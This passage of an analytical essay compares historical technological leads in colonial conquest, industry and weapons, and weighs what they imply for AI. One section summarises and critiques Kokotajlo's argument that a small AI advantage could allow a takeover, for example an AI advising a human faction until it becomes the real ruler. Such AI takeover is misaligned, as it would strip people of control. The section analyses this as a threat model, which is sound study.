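and together they commit P/(c₁ + c₂).

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the fixed cost is 1. If both rulers have a political cost of 1, they will both fight for a prize worth at least 4, so they fight and commit 5 units. If one ruler's cost rises to 3, both would fight only if the prize were worth at least 16, so he stays out and the other ruler takes the prize without fighting. If both have a cost of 5, they still fight but commit only 1 unit.

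Hoffman assumes that armies improve their weapons by using them, so progress depends on heavy spending in actual wars. European kings resembled the two evenly matched rulers with low costs. China usually had no equal nearby, and its main enemies were nomads, against whom early guns were less useful. Indian rulers fought constantly, but they had trouble raising money and adopted most new weapons from Europe.

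The model explains the nineteenth century less well. The main European powers were at war 71 per cent of the time between 1550 and 1600, but only 23 per cent of the time between 1850 and 1900, when their lead over everyone else was growing fastest. In his later book, Hoffman attributes the nineteenth-century progress largely to research and industry during an armed peace.

The political scientist Jason Sharman doubts that the earlier lead mattered much. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he points out that the innovations that defined European warfare were absent from expeditions overseas. Small bands of Europeans succeeded by finding local allies, and above all by deferring to states too strong to fight. Kinkel (2019), reviewing Sharman's 2019 book *Empires of the Weak*, notes that the Ottomans beat European armies more often than they lost to them in North Africa and eastern Europe.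 Hoffman can reply that Europeans held a third of the globe by 1800, but much of that was in the Americas, where disease and allies helped them.

The dispute matters less for the industrial period. Kinkel accepts that between 1800 and 1950 industry "really did give Europeans a technological advantage", and that advantage is necessary to explain the outcome of the Battle of Omdurman.

Even then Europeans relied heavily on the people they ruled. Two-thirds of Kitchener's army was Egyptian or Sudanese. In India around 1900, about 1,000 senior civil servants and 75,000 British soldiers controlled nearly 300 million people with the help of roughly twice as many Indian soldiers. The historian Robert Gildea observes in *Empires of the Mind* that by 1914 empires depended on armies and taxes raised locally. Where Europeans could not divide their opponents, conquest required large armies. France needed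 more than 100,000 soldiers in Algeria by 1846, about a third of its army. Better weapons and local allies reinforced each other, since people are more willing to join the side that usually wins.

### The conquistadors as precedents for an AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, looked further back in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He was answering people, including Christiano and Grace, who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. He gave three examples of tiny forces that conquered much larger societies:

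- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and overthrew the Aztec empire in two years.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men and captured its emperor at their first meeting.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, seized the main ports of the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo argues that the European conquerors had better, but not overwhelmingly better, technology than their victims, and more experience of conquest. They knew how to recruit allies, take hostages and break promises at the right moment. He concludes that an AI with a moderate advantage in technology and cunning might also take over, perhaps by advising a human faction until the AI became the real ruler.

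Kokotajlo's critics objected that smallpox was the main cause of the conquests. He briefly added a caveat that such takeovers might need a time of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three history books. In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. He has a reasonable case. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and been driven out of the city, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. It does not explain Albuquerque's success, because people in Asia already had immunity. Hoffman makes similar points, and doubts that smallpox had reached the Incas before Pizarro did. Disease mattered more later, when it left the surviving population too small to resist settlers.

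The objection about allies is more serious. In the final siege of the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The siege looks more like a rebellion by the Aztecs' neighbours, which the Spanish joined and then took over, than a conquest by a tiny force. This fits Kokotajlo's scenario of an AI that works through human supporters, but it is poor evidence that a small force can defeat a united opponent. Pizarro is a better example, since he captured the Inca emperor without native allies, although he needed them to hold the country.

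Kokotajlo also understates the conquistadors' failures, which he says were not many. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522.

### How long colonial rule lasted

Spain ruled Mexico for 300 years, and descendants of Spanish settlers led much of the revolt that ended Spanish rule. Britain controlled parts of India from 1757 to 1947. Most of tropical Africa came under European rule in the 1880s and 1890s and was independent by the mid-1960s. Sudan became independent in 1956, 58 years after the Battle of Omdurman.

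The European powers still had better weapons than their colonies when the empires collapsed. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and gave up Algeria two years later, although its army of more than 400,000 men had mostly beaten the rebels in the field. By then, two world wars had left the European powers in debt, and Japan's victories in 1941 and 1942 had shown that they could lose. Nationalist parties persuaded many of the soldiers, clerks and taxpayers on whom colonial governments depended to stop cooperating. Rebels could also get modern weapons from the Soviet Union and China, as the Vietnamese did before they defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Voters in France and Britain would not support the effort needed to govern against so much resistance.

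Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* treats the whole period as an exception, and the publisher's description of the book calls late imperialism "relatively transient". That is fair for most of Asia and Africa but wrong for North America and Australia, where settlers took the land, came to outnumber the original inhabitants and never left. Their domination has lasted so far, but it came from replacing the original population rather than ruling it.

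### What industrial powers did not face

Industrial states also had leads over one another, and Britain's was very large for a time, but the conditions that made colonial conquest possible were mostly missing between them. A great power had its own steelworks, engineers and banks, so it could copy a new weapon in a few years, as Germany did with the dreadnought. It could also usually find a foreign seller, because the agreement among these states to keep rifles from Africans had no equivalent for battleships sold to one another. A conqueror would have found far fewer local people willing to serve in its army and collect its taxes, especially after nationalism spread. The Sudanese could not attack London when Kitchener invaded, but any European power that invaded another had to expect shells, blockades or bombs in return.

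## Industrial leadership in Britain and the United States

Britain's monopoly on dreadnoughts lasted less than three years, and the United States' monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four. Industrial leads have lasted much longer. Britain was the world's largest manufacturer for several decades of the nineteenth century, and the United States then held that position for more than a hundred years. Both leads depended on general-purpose technologies, which improve over time and spread through the whole economy. Electricity is the usual example, and many economists expect AI to be another.

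### Shares of world manufacturing

In 1982, the economic historian Paul Bairoch published the standard estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives the shares up to 1900.

| Share of world manufacturing (%) | Britain | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 22.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 6.2 |
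| 1913 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 32.0 | 3.6 |
| 1953 | 8.4 | 5.9 (West only) | 44.7 | 2.3 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 5.3 (West only) | 31.5 | 5.0 |

All such figures are rough. A different series, on a Fordham University website, gives 1913 shares of 35.8 per cent for the United States, 15.7 for Germany and 14.0 for Britain, but the ranking is the same.

How long Britain led depends on the measure. In total output, it had only just passed China by 1860, and the United States passed it before 1900, so its lead lasted about thirty years. Its lead in output per person lasted much longer. Bairoch's index of industrialisation per person, reprinted in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, sets Britain in 1900 at 100, with the United States at 69 and Germany at 52. Britain had been ahead of both since 1750. By 1913 the United States had overtaken it, with 126 to Britain's 115.

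The American share peaked after the Second World War, which had wrecked most other industrial countries. Writers often put it at about half in 1945, though nobody has good figures for that year. Japan almost caught up in 1995, with 22.0 per cent to America's 22.2, according to United Nations data charted by FEE, an American free-market foundation. The yen was unusually strong that year, which made Japanese output look larger in dollars. In 2007 the United States still had 20 per cent and China 12, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Indicators for Large Emerging Economies*. China took first place around 2010.

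A European think tank estimated that in 2020 China had 35 per cent of the world's gross manufacturing production and the United States 12 per cent (reported in Norton 2024, *China is world's sole manufacturing superpower, with 35% of global output*). Gross production counts the steel in a car twice, once at the steelworks and again at the car factory, which favours a country that makes its own parts. Measured only by the value each factory adds, China's share in the early 2020s was nearer 30 per cent and the American share about 16.

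Neither leader could use its industry to control other great powers. In 1914 the United States had by far the most factories but only 164,000 soldiers and sailors, fewer than Japan or any of the European great powers, according to American Affairs' *Analogy and Strategy*. It had chosen not to turn its wealth into armed force. Even in the late 1940s, when it had perhaps half of the world's manufacturing and the only atomic bombs, it could not get the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe.

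### Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports

Britain tried for more than a century to stop its technology from leaving the country. A 1719 law made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and an artisan who ignored an order to come home could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. By 1750 a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison for each worker he recruited. In the 1770s and 1780s Parliament also banned the export of most textile machinery.

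Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had built a working mill in Rhode Island from memory. This was about twenty years after Richard Arkwright opened the first water-powered cotton mill in England. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began making textile machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his son's works there later sold steam engines and machinery across Europe. Smugglers sent machines abroad in pieces, which customs officers could rarely identify.

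Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824, after a committee heard how easily workers evaded it. From 1825 the government licensed many machine exports, and in 1843 it dropped the remaining restrictions. British machine makers had wanted to sell abroad, while cotton manufacturers had wanted to keep machines from foreign competitors.

The bans may have delayed foreign competitors by some years, but Britain did not need them to stay ahead. Its share of world manufacturing kept rising for almost forty years after the last ban ended. Industry also spread slowly to countries that nobody was trying to keep out. Bénétrix and his co-authors find that poorer countries began to industrialise quickly in the late nineteenth century, but that the process peaked only between 1950 and 1973.

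### Two explanations of industrial leadership

The older explanation focuses on leading sectors, which are new industries that grow very fast because of a recent invention. The usual examples are cotton textiles, steel, chemicals and cars. The country that invents the product sells it at home, then exports it, and earns monopoly profits until foreigners learn to make it. On this view, a country leads the world economy while it dominates the newest industries, and declines when another country dominates the next ones. If this is right, Britain's bans made sense, because smuggled machines helped foreigners end the monopoly sooner.

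The political scientist Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argues that industrial leadership depends most on how widely a country uses a general-purpose technology. Several countries usually develop such a technology at about the same time, so no country has a monopoly. The largest gains come decades later, after thousands of firms have redesigned their products and factories around it. This takes many ordinary engineers and mechanics, and Ding thinks the country that trains the most will pull ahead.

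A small productivity gain across much of the economy can raise national output more than a large gain in one small industry. If an industry that makes up 2 per cent of the economy doubles its productivity, national output rises by about 2 per cent. If a technology makes firms in 60 per cent of the economy 10 per cent more productive, output rises by 6 per cent.

### Cotton, dyes and electronics

Historians of leading sectors credit Britain's early lead to cotton and the steam engine. Ding counters that steam power spread too slowly to explain much growth before 1840, and that Britain gained more from using iron machinery in many industries. France had better schools for top scientists and engineers, but too few mechanics to install the new machines, repair them and adapt them to new uses. This shortage also meant that a smuggled machine was often worth less than its buyer had hoped.

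The leading-sector theory fits the period from 1870 to 1914 poorly, because the United States overtook Britain in output per person without leading in synthetic dyes. Germany made more than 85 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes in 1913 and had the best university chemists, while the United States had only seven dye makers in 1914. Electricity arrived too late to put America ahead. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and a quarter in 1909.

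Ding credits machine tools, the machines that cut metal parts. American manufacturers used a series of specialised machines, each doing one operation, to make parts so alike that a worker could assemble them without filing them to fit. The method spread from guns and clocks to sewing machines, harvesters, bicycles and eventually cars. British machine tools were better made, but in 1907 American industry used more than twice as much machine power per hour of work as Britain's, and about 2.8 times as much as Germany's.

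The United States also trained far more engineers. It had 14,130 engineering students in 1906, about ten times as many as Britain and five times as many per person. When the British government tried to use American methods at its Enfield rifle factory, it could not find enough workers with the right skills.

Even in chemicals, Germany's lead in invention did not bring it the largest gains. In the 1920s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began teaching chemical processes as combinations of a few basic steps, such as condensing and crystallising, used in many industries. An engineer with this training could move from oil refining to food processing. German companies kept their chemists and mechanical engineers apart, and Germany did not make chemical engineering a separate university subject until after the Second World War.

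Japan in the 1980s is the hardest case for the leading-sector theory. Japanese companies took over much of the world market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. In a 1990 poll, 58 per cent of Americans thought Japan's economic power was a greater threat to their security than the Soviet army. Then Japanese productivity growth fell from 2.4 per cent a year between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2 per cent in the rest of the 1990s. Japan's computer and electronics makers did about as well as America's, but American firms improved much faster in the industries that used computers, especially services.

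### Objections to Ding's argument

In two of his three cases, Ding already knew that a technological revolution had come with a new economic leader. Choosing such cases is a normal way to study how a cause produces its effect, but it cannot show how often a technology spreads widely without changing which country leads. The third case, Japan, had no change of leader, and Ding says it gives his theory only muted support. A simpler explanation for Japan's slump is the collapse of its property and share prices and the banking crisis that followed. A defender of the leading-sector theory could also argue that the most important new industries of the 1990s were software and microprocessors, in which the United States led.

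Ding also has a lot of freedom to choose the decisive technology. He picks iron machinery for the first industrial revolution and machine tools for the second, and passes over steam and electricity because they spread at the wrong time. He gives reasons for each choice, but his theory is hard to prove wrong if he can choose the technology after the event. In *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), the economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the idea of a general-purpose technology explains much.

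*The decline and fall of Britain*, published in Works in Progress, reports that American industry already produced 50 per cent more per worker than British industry in 1870, and twice as much by 1914. Ding dates the great spread of machine tools from about 1880, so it may have widened an existing American lead rather than created it. Stephen Broadberry, in *Market Services and the Productivity Race* (2006), argues that the United States overtook Britain across the whole economy, not just in industry, mainly because of services and the movement of workers out of farming, which have little to do with machine tools.

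Germany's productivity relative to Britain's is also disputed. Ding says that Germany never became more productive than Britain, which is true of the whole economy. But Crafts, another economic historian, finds that Germany was ahead in industry by 1913. Broadberry and Burhop's *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* finds that manufacturing productivity was roughly equal in the two countries from 1871 to 1938. In a war, output per worker may also matter less than having the right industries. Germany made more steel in 1914 than Britain, France and Russia combined. When the British blockade cut off the natural nitrates Germany needed for explosives, German chemical companies made synthetic ones. Without these, Germany would probably have had to stop fighting long before 1918.

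American Affairs argues for a simpler explanation, that the United States and Germany were bigger than Britain. In 1890 the United States had 62.6 million people to Britain's 37.4 million, and far more land and raw materials. Size cannot directly explain why each American worker produced more, but it helps, because specialised machines are profitable only if enough people will buy identical products.

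Ding's stronger argument is that dominating a famous new industry does not bring economic leadership. Germany and Japan both dominated such industries without becoming the world's leading economy. His evidence that engineering skills made the difference is reasonable but much easier to dispute.

### How electricity changed armed forces

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) asked whether general-purpose technologies affect armies and navies in the same slow way. They studied electricity and expected to find many small military uses, a large indirect effect through industry, and a long delay.

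In the 1880s and 1890s people expected electricity to produce a decisive weapon. One magazine imagined engines that would give the enemy electric shocks, and another predicted rays of destruction. Armed forces actually got searchlights, telephones, radio and electric firing of guns. Even the dreadnought depended on electricity, because officers used electrical equipment to measure range and direct all the heavy guns together, but none of these electrical devices could have decided a war by itself.

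Electricity had its larger effect indirectly, through manufacturing. Electric motors let factories arrange their machines for mass production, and in the Second World War the United States built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

The first practical dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, dates from 1866, but even the most advanced armed forces did not make full use of the main electrical inventions until just before 1914. Some of the delay was the armed forces' own fault. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it, partly because senior officers disliked the idea that headquarters could give them orders at sea. Skilled people were also scarce. An electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, compared with about $100 for a civilian with the same skills.

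Some scholars, including Horowitz, have argued that a technology driven by private companies will spread quickly between armed forces and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe think it can widen those gaps instead, because a military needs a strong civilian industry to draw on. They compare Britain, which had a strong electrical industry, with Russia, which did not.

The Russian military paid for electrical research, trained specialists and made good electric mines, and in 1904 it became the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle. But Russia had no leading electrical company and imported many essential parts, and the First World War cut off those imports. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could follow the Russians' orders by listening to their radio messages, and they took about 100,000 prisoners.

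Ding and Dafoe test whether Russia was bad at adopting new technology in general by looking at submarines, a narrower technology of the same period. They find that Russia was much closer to Britain in this field. It launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912, and its submarines sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea.

The comparison is clever but imperfect. Submarines of the time ran on electric motors when submerged, so they were partly an electrical technology themselves. Russia's weak industry also hurt its submarines, since many of its newest ones went to war with underpowered substitutes after the German engines it had ordered failed to arrive. It is also a single comparison between two countries that differed in many other ways. Still, it shows that buying a few good devices is very different from being able to use a technology everywhere.

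### What the two theories imply for AI

The leading-sector theory suggests that the country with the best AI companies will soon gain a great deal. It therefore supports racing to be first and guarding the results. But even this theory does not predict a permanent advantage, because the profits disappear once other countries can make the same product.

If Ding is right, being first matters much less. In 2021 he expected AI to take several decades to spread through the economy, and he thought the United States was better placed than China to use it widely. Ding and Dafoe add that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. They expect most of those effects to come through intelligence, logistics, communications and manufacturing rather than autonomous weapons. If the strongest military powers also have the strongest civilian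 AI industries, AI would reinforce the existing military balance.

Under Ding's theory, the figures to watch are adoption rates, which are hard to compare between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that about 28 per cent of working-age people in the United States and 16 per cent in China used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Microsoft based these estimates largely on use of its own products, which are less common in China. A Chinese government agency counted 515 million users in June 2025, more than a third of the population. None of these figures measures how much AI has changed the way firms work, which is what the theory is about.

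People have taken up AI much faster than American factories took up electric motors. Many workers can use AI on a computer they already own, while a factory had to buy motors and rearrange its machines. The 2050s may therefore be too late a date, though a firm that gives its staff a chatbot has not yet rebuilt its business around AI.

AGI would also weaken Ding's argument. In his cases, technologies spread slowly largely because too few people had the skills to adapt them, and AGI could do much of that work itself. Factories and power stations would still take time to build, but a country that kept AGI to itself could spread it through its economy much faster than Britain or the United States spread their machines. If other countries could get it too, those with the fewest engineers might gain the most.

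## How fast rivals caught up, and why some leads lasted longer

Rivals have usually copied a new weapon within five years. The table gives the lag for seven weapons, measured from when the first country put a working version into service to when another great power did. For atomic bombs and intercontinental missiles, the lag is measured between each country's first successful test, because other governments reacted to the tests without waiting for deployment.

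| Weapon | First version | First rival version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironclad warship | France, *Gloire*, August 1860 | Britain, *Warrior*, August 1861 | 1 year |
| Dreadnought | Britain, *Dreadnought*, December 1906 | Germany, *Nassau*, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
| Aircraft carrier | Britain, *Argus*, September 1918 | United States, *Langley*, March 1922 | 3 years 6 months |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
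| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, R-7, August 1957 | United States, Atlas, November 1958 | 1 year 3 months |
| Multiple warheads (MIRVs) | United States, Minuteman III, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, F-117, October 1983 | China, J-20, autumn 2017 | 34 years |

The choice of dates can even change who came first. The R-7 flew its full range 15 months before Atlas did, but the first Atlas went on alert in October 1959, before the Soviet armed forces formally accepted the R-7 in January 1960. The lag for stealth also depends on the starting point, because the F-117 was an attack aircraft and the J-20 is a fighter. Counting from the first American stealth fighter, the F-22, which entered service in 2005, cuts the lag to 12 years, still more than twice as long as any other in the table.

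A lag can be short because the rival started building before the leader's ship was launched. *Gloire* was a wooden ship with iron plates on its sides, and France hoped it would cancel Britain's large lead in wooden battleships. But Britain laid down *Warrior* in May 1859, six months before France launched *Gloire*. *Warrior* was faster, more than 50% larger, and had a hull made entirely of iron. France gained about a year before Britain's bigger shipyards put Britain back in front. Britain was following a policy of letting others innovate, which Fisher gave up in 1905.

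The rival's version could also be poor. *Langley*, for example, was a converted coal ship that could manage only about 15 knots, too slow to keep up with a battle fleet.

### Cost, organisation and the aircraft carrier

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), tries to explain why some military innovations spread faster than others. He argues that to adopt an innovation, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and a military flexible enough to change how it recruits, trains and fights. He calls the first requirement financial intensity, which depends mainly on unit cost and is lower for technologies that civilians also use. The second is organisational capital, a military's capacity for change. He estimates it from how broadly a military defines its job, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without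 a change of regime or a lost war.

Other states start to react at what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when the first user shows everyone roughly what the innovation can do. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. A state can then try to adopt the innovation or counter it with something else, seek allies, or declare itself neutral.

Horowitz's theory predicts that expensive innovations spread slowly and favour states that are already rich. Innovations that force a military to reorganise also spread slowly, and their first users keep the advantage for longer. But rich states with large bureaucracies can find reorganising harder than smaller states do. Horowitz rates nuclear weapons as expensive but easy to fit into an existing military, battleships as moderately demanding in both cost and reorganisation, and suicide bombing as cheap but hard for established terrorist groups to adopt.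 Carriers are the most demanding of his cases because they are expensive and also require a lot of reorganisation.

The newest American carrier, *Gerald R. Ford*, cost about $13 billion without its aircraft. The navy also has to train pilots to land on a moving deck, provide escorts and supply ships, and promote officers who understand flying over those who understand guns. Britain had the first carrier but failed to organise its forces well around it. It gave the Royal Air Force control of its naval aircraft in 1918 and did not return full control to the navy until 1939. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* contrasts the British navy's trouble adapting its command structure and doctrine with the way the American and Japanese navies embraced carriers. In December 1941 Japan sent six carriers against Pearl Harbor as a single force.

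The theory predicts that few states will try to copy the American carrier fleet because the costs and organisational demands are so high, and few have. A review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes Horowitz's finding that most countries much prefer to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The Soviet Union did this for decades and did not get a carrier for conventional jets until about 1990. Britain and France kept a few smaller carriers, and most other American allies relied on the US Navy. China began with missiles and later added carriers, commissioning a rebuilt Soviet one in 2012 and the *Fujian*, its first with catapults, in November 2025.

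The three and a half years in the table therefore measure how long Britain was the only country with a carrier. The American lead in using carriers together, at long range and in large numbers, has lasted for about eighty years, but it gives less of an advantage than it used to. The Hoover Institution's *The Surface Fleet* reports that improvements in finding and striking ships have put the long-term future of carriers in doubt.

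### Criticism of Horowitz's measures

How well the theory fits the history of carriers depends partly on what counts as adopting them. Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* complains that Horowitz seems to require a full American-style carrier group before he counts a country as an adopter. France's *Charles de Gaulle*, which launches jets by catapult, does not qualify. If it did, the American monopoly would look shorter and the theory's prediction less impressive.

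The same reviewer finds organisational capital too vague to measure. Horowitz does not define it directly, so it is tempting to infer from a navy's success that the navy had enough of it. The reviewer adds that a modern Swedish submarine and an American F-18 fighter cost similar amounts and make roughly similar demands on an organisation, yet far more countries fly jet fighters than operate submarines.

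Horowitz's theory also leaves out how badly a state wants a weapon. North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies, while the much richer South Korea gave up its programme in return for American protection. Horowitz can reasonably reply that he treats money and organisation as necessary, not sufficient. But even a poor government can find a lot of money for a weapon if it is willing to let its people go hungry.

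Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two researchers on military technology, made a more technical criticism of Horowitz's statistics on 233 terrorist groups. Horowitz used a group's age to estimate how rigid it was, and calculated age by subtracting its founding year from 2006. Gilli and Gilli (2015) point out in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that a group that existed only in 1983 would therefore count as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may have adopted it because they were young and flexible, or because suicide attacks were common when they formed. Horowitz answered that the important question was whether a group began before or after 1981, when suicide bombing appeared. The Gillis replied that this measured the period a group existed in rather than its flexibility.

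The Gillis have the stronger argument in this exchange, but it is about terrorists, not navies. They too think organisational problems slow the spread of military innovations in general.

### Whether copying has become harder

Stealth took far longer to spread than anything else in the table. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, think this reflects a lasting change. They argue that modern weapons are too complex for a latecomer to gain an advantage by copying what works and skipping the mistakes. Many scholars assume latecomers have this advantage, and the Gillis accept that they did around 1900.

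A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, and *n* parts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so an aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds to the work. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

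Copying is cheaper than inventing only if the imitator can easily get the necessary factories and skills, and if the inventor's knowledge spreads. Around 1900 both were usually true. Factories used the same machine tools for sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and Rolls-Royce was making a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Today much of the equipment has no civilian use, and the tolerances are so tiny that three screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's stealth.

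Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people have learned it from experience and cannot fully write it down. It is spread among thousands of people, so a spy or a defector can bring only a fraction of it. The United States itself lost much of its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records of the process it used in the 1980s and most of the staff had left. Relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

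The Gillis' example of Soviet submarines is less convincing, because it shows that a country without the right tools may still be able to buy them. Spies told the Soviet Union how to make quiet American propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, the Soviets bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, with controls from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, in breach of Western export rules.

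### German battleships and Chinese fighters

To test their theory, the Gillis compare Germany's response to the dreadnought with China's response to the F-22. They chose a case in which copying should have been easy for China. China's economy grew by more than 3,000 per cent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 per cent between 1890 and 1916. China's military spending rose roughly tenfold over its period, while Germany's only doubled. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and China obtained the wreck of the F-117 that Serbia shot down.

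Tirpitz had held up German research on turbines to save money, and the German navy had ignored early reports about all-big-gun ships. Germany still matched the British design within three to five years, and soon did better in some respects. Six inches of Krupp armour gave about as much protection as eight inches of a competing type. At Jutland, by the Gillis' count, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 per cent of British shells. These hit rates are limited evidence of the quality of each side's equipment, because they also depend on training and visibility.

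China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017. The J-20 was easier to detect from the side and rear than the F-22, and its engines were older and weaker than its designers wanted. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and one of the new engines exploded in a ground test. Copying saved little time, because the F-22 had also taken about twenty years. It saved some money, since a J-20 cost an estimated $100–120 million and an F-22 about $143 million.

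The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two cases. The Gillis count Germany's lag from the appearance of *Dreadnought*, but China's from the start of its own project, years before the F-22 was in service. By the rule used in the table above, the lags are 2 years 10 months for Germany and 12 years for China. Germany also started from a stronger position. In 1905 it was already building modern battleships and had one of the world's best steel industries, while China in the 1990s had little experience beyond Soviet aircraft designs of the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the extra time probably reflects how far behind China was, rather than how complex fighters have become.

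Richer countries have also had trouble building advanced fighters, which supports the Gillis' argument. Japan worked with American companies on its F-2 fighter and got an aircraft no better than the F-16 it was based on, at twice the price or more. The US Air Force estimated in 2017 that restarting production of its own F-22, six years after stopping, would cost $10 billion. Copying advanced aircraft has almost certainly become harder, but two cases are too few to tell by how much.

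### Replies to the Gillis

Robert Farley, a political scientist, argued in The Diplomat that the dreadnought was a poor analogy for the F-22 because the dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technology, while stealth required new research. He thought guided weapons were a better modern parallel to the dreadnought, and that China had mastered them more successfully than stealth. He also noted that many industrial countries can build ballistic and cruise missiles. Whether they do depends largely on political choices, and export controls and the arms trade also affect which countries obtain which weapons.

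In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat, the Gillis replied that the dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day and used several parts that were still new. Engineers invented the steam turbine in 1884, but it did not reach warships until the late 1890s. The F-22 also improved on existing stealth, engines and sensors. On radar, the F-117 looks about the size of a golf ball and the F-22 that of a metal marble. In the second part of the reply, also in The Diplomat, they added that China was behind in engines and software as well as stealth.

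This answers the objection about comparing ships and fighters fairly well, but it doesn't address missiles, which matter more for American power near China. The Gillis concede that some of the weapons China could use to contest the western Pacific are cheap and fairly simple. Their theory explains why China struggled to build a fighter like the F-22, but China doesn't need such a fighter to attack the runways F-22s use, because it can use missiles.

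The Gillis had criticised Horowitz, among other scholars, for writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. He and Shahryar Pasandideh disputed the Gillis' article in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), an exchange in *International Security*, the journal that had published the article. Despite this dispute, Horowitz and the Gillis both treat the ability to absorb an innovation as scarce, though Horowitz looks for it in armed forces and the Gillis look for it in the companies that make the weapons.

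China has made a lot of progress with stealth aircraft since 2019. It now builds the J-20 with Chinese engines, and by late 2025 outside estimates put the fleet at around 300, compared with about 185 American F-22s. It showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in November 2024 and launched one by catapult from the carrier *Fujian* the following year. Two large tailless aircraft, apparently meant to succeed the J-20, made test flights in December 2024. The United States and its allies still have far more stealth aircraft, because they have received over 1,200 F-35s. The J-20 is not known to have fought an American aircraft, so its quality in combat is uncertain.

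The Gillis argued that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply by copying, not that it would fail to catch up at all, and they were right about the J-20. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) covers Chinese forces as a whole and attributes most of their current capabilities to absorbed foreign technology, though it agrees that the most advanced technology is difficult to copy. An American planner in 2005 could safely have counted on stealth for a decade, but not for thirty years.

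### The seven cases compared

The lags cover single weapons. The next table applies the four questions to the seven broader cases, several of which never involved a monopoly.

| | How large was the lead? | How long did it last? | Did it bring political control? | Could the holder stop others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | One ship to none, then 29 to 17 | Under 3 years for the design, longer in numbers | Very little | No, short of attacking the German fleet |
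| Strategic bombing | No monopoly, but Allied control of the air over Germany in 1944 | About a year, until victory | Only together with invasion | Only by winning the war |
| Atomic monopoly | Complete, but few usable bombs before 1948 | 4 years | Firmer alliances, but no control over the Soviet Union | Tried secrecy, buying uranium and a treaty, and ruled out war |
| Missile defence | No working shield against a large attack | No lead yet | No | No, and rivals added warheads and decoys |
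| Precision weapons | Enormous against Iraq | Just over 20 years against great powers, longer against weak states | Won battles but could not govern | No |
| Colonial firepower | Enormous | About 60 to 190 years in most of Africa and India | Yes, with local soldiers and officials | Partly, by limiting arms sales and armies |
| Industrial leadership | Britain made 23 per cent of world manufactures in 1880 | About 30 years for Britain, over 100 for the United States | Not over other great powers | Britain tried until 1843 and failed |

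Colonial rule is the only case in which the winners gained lasting control over the people they defeated. It is also the only case in which most of the losers could neither make the weapons nor retaliate against the winner's country.

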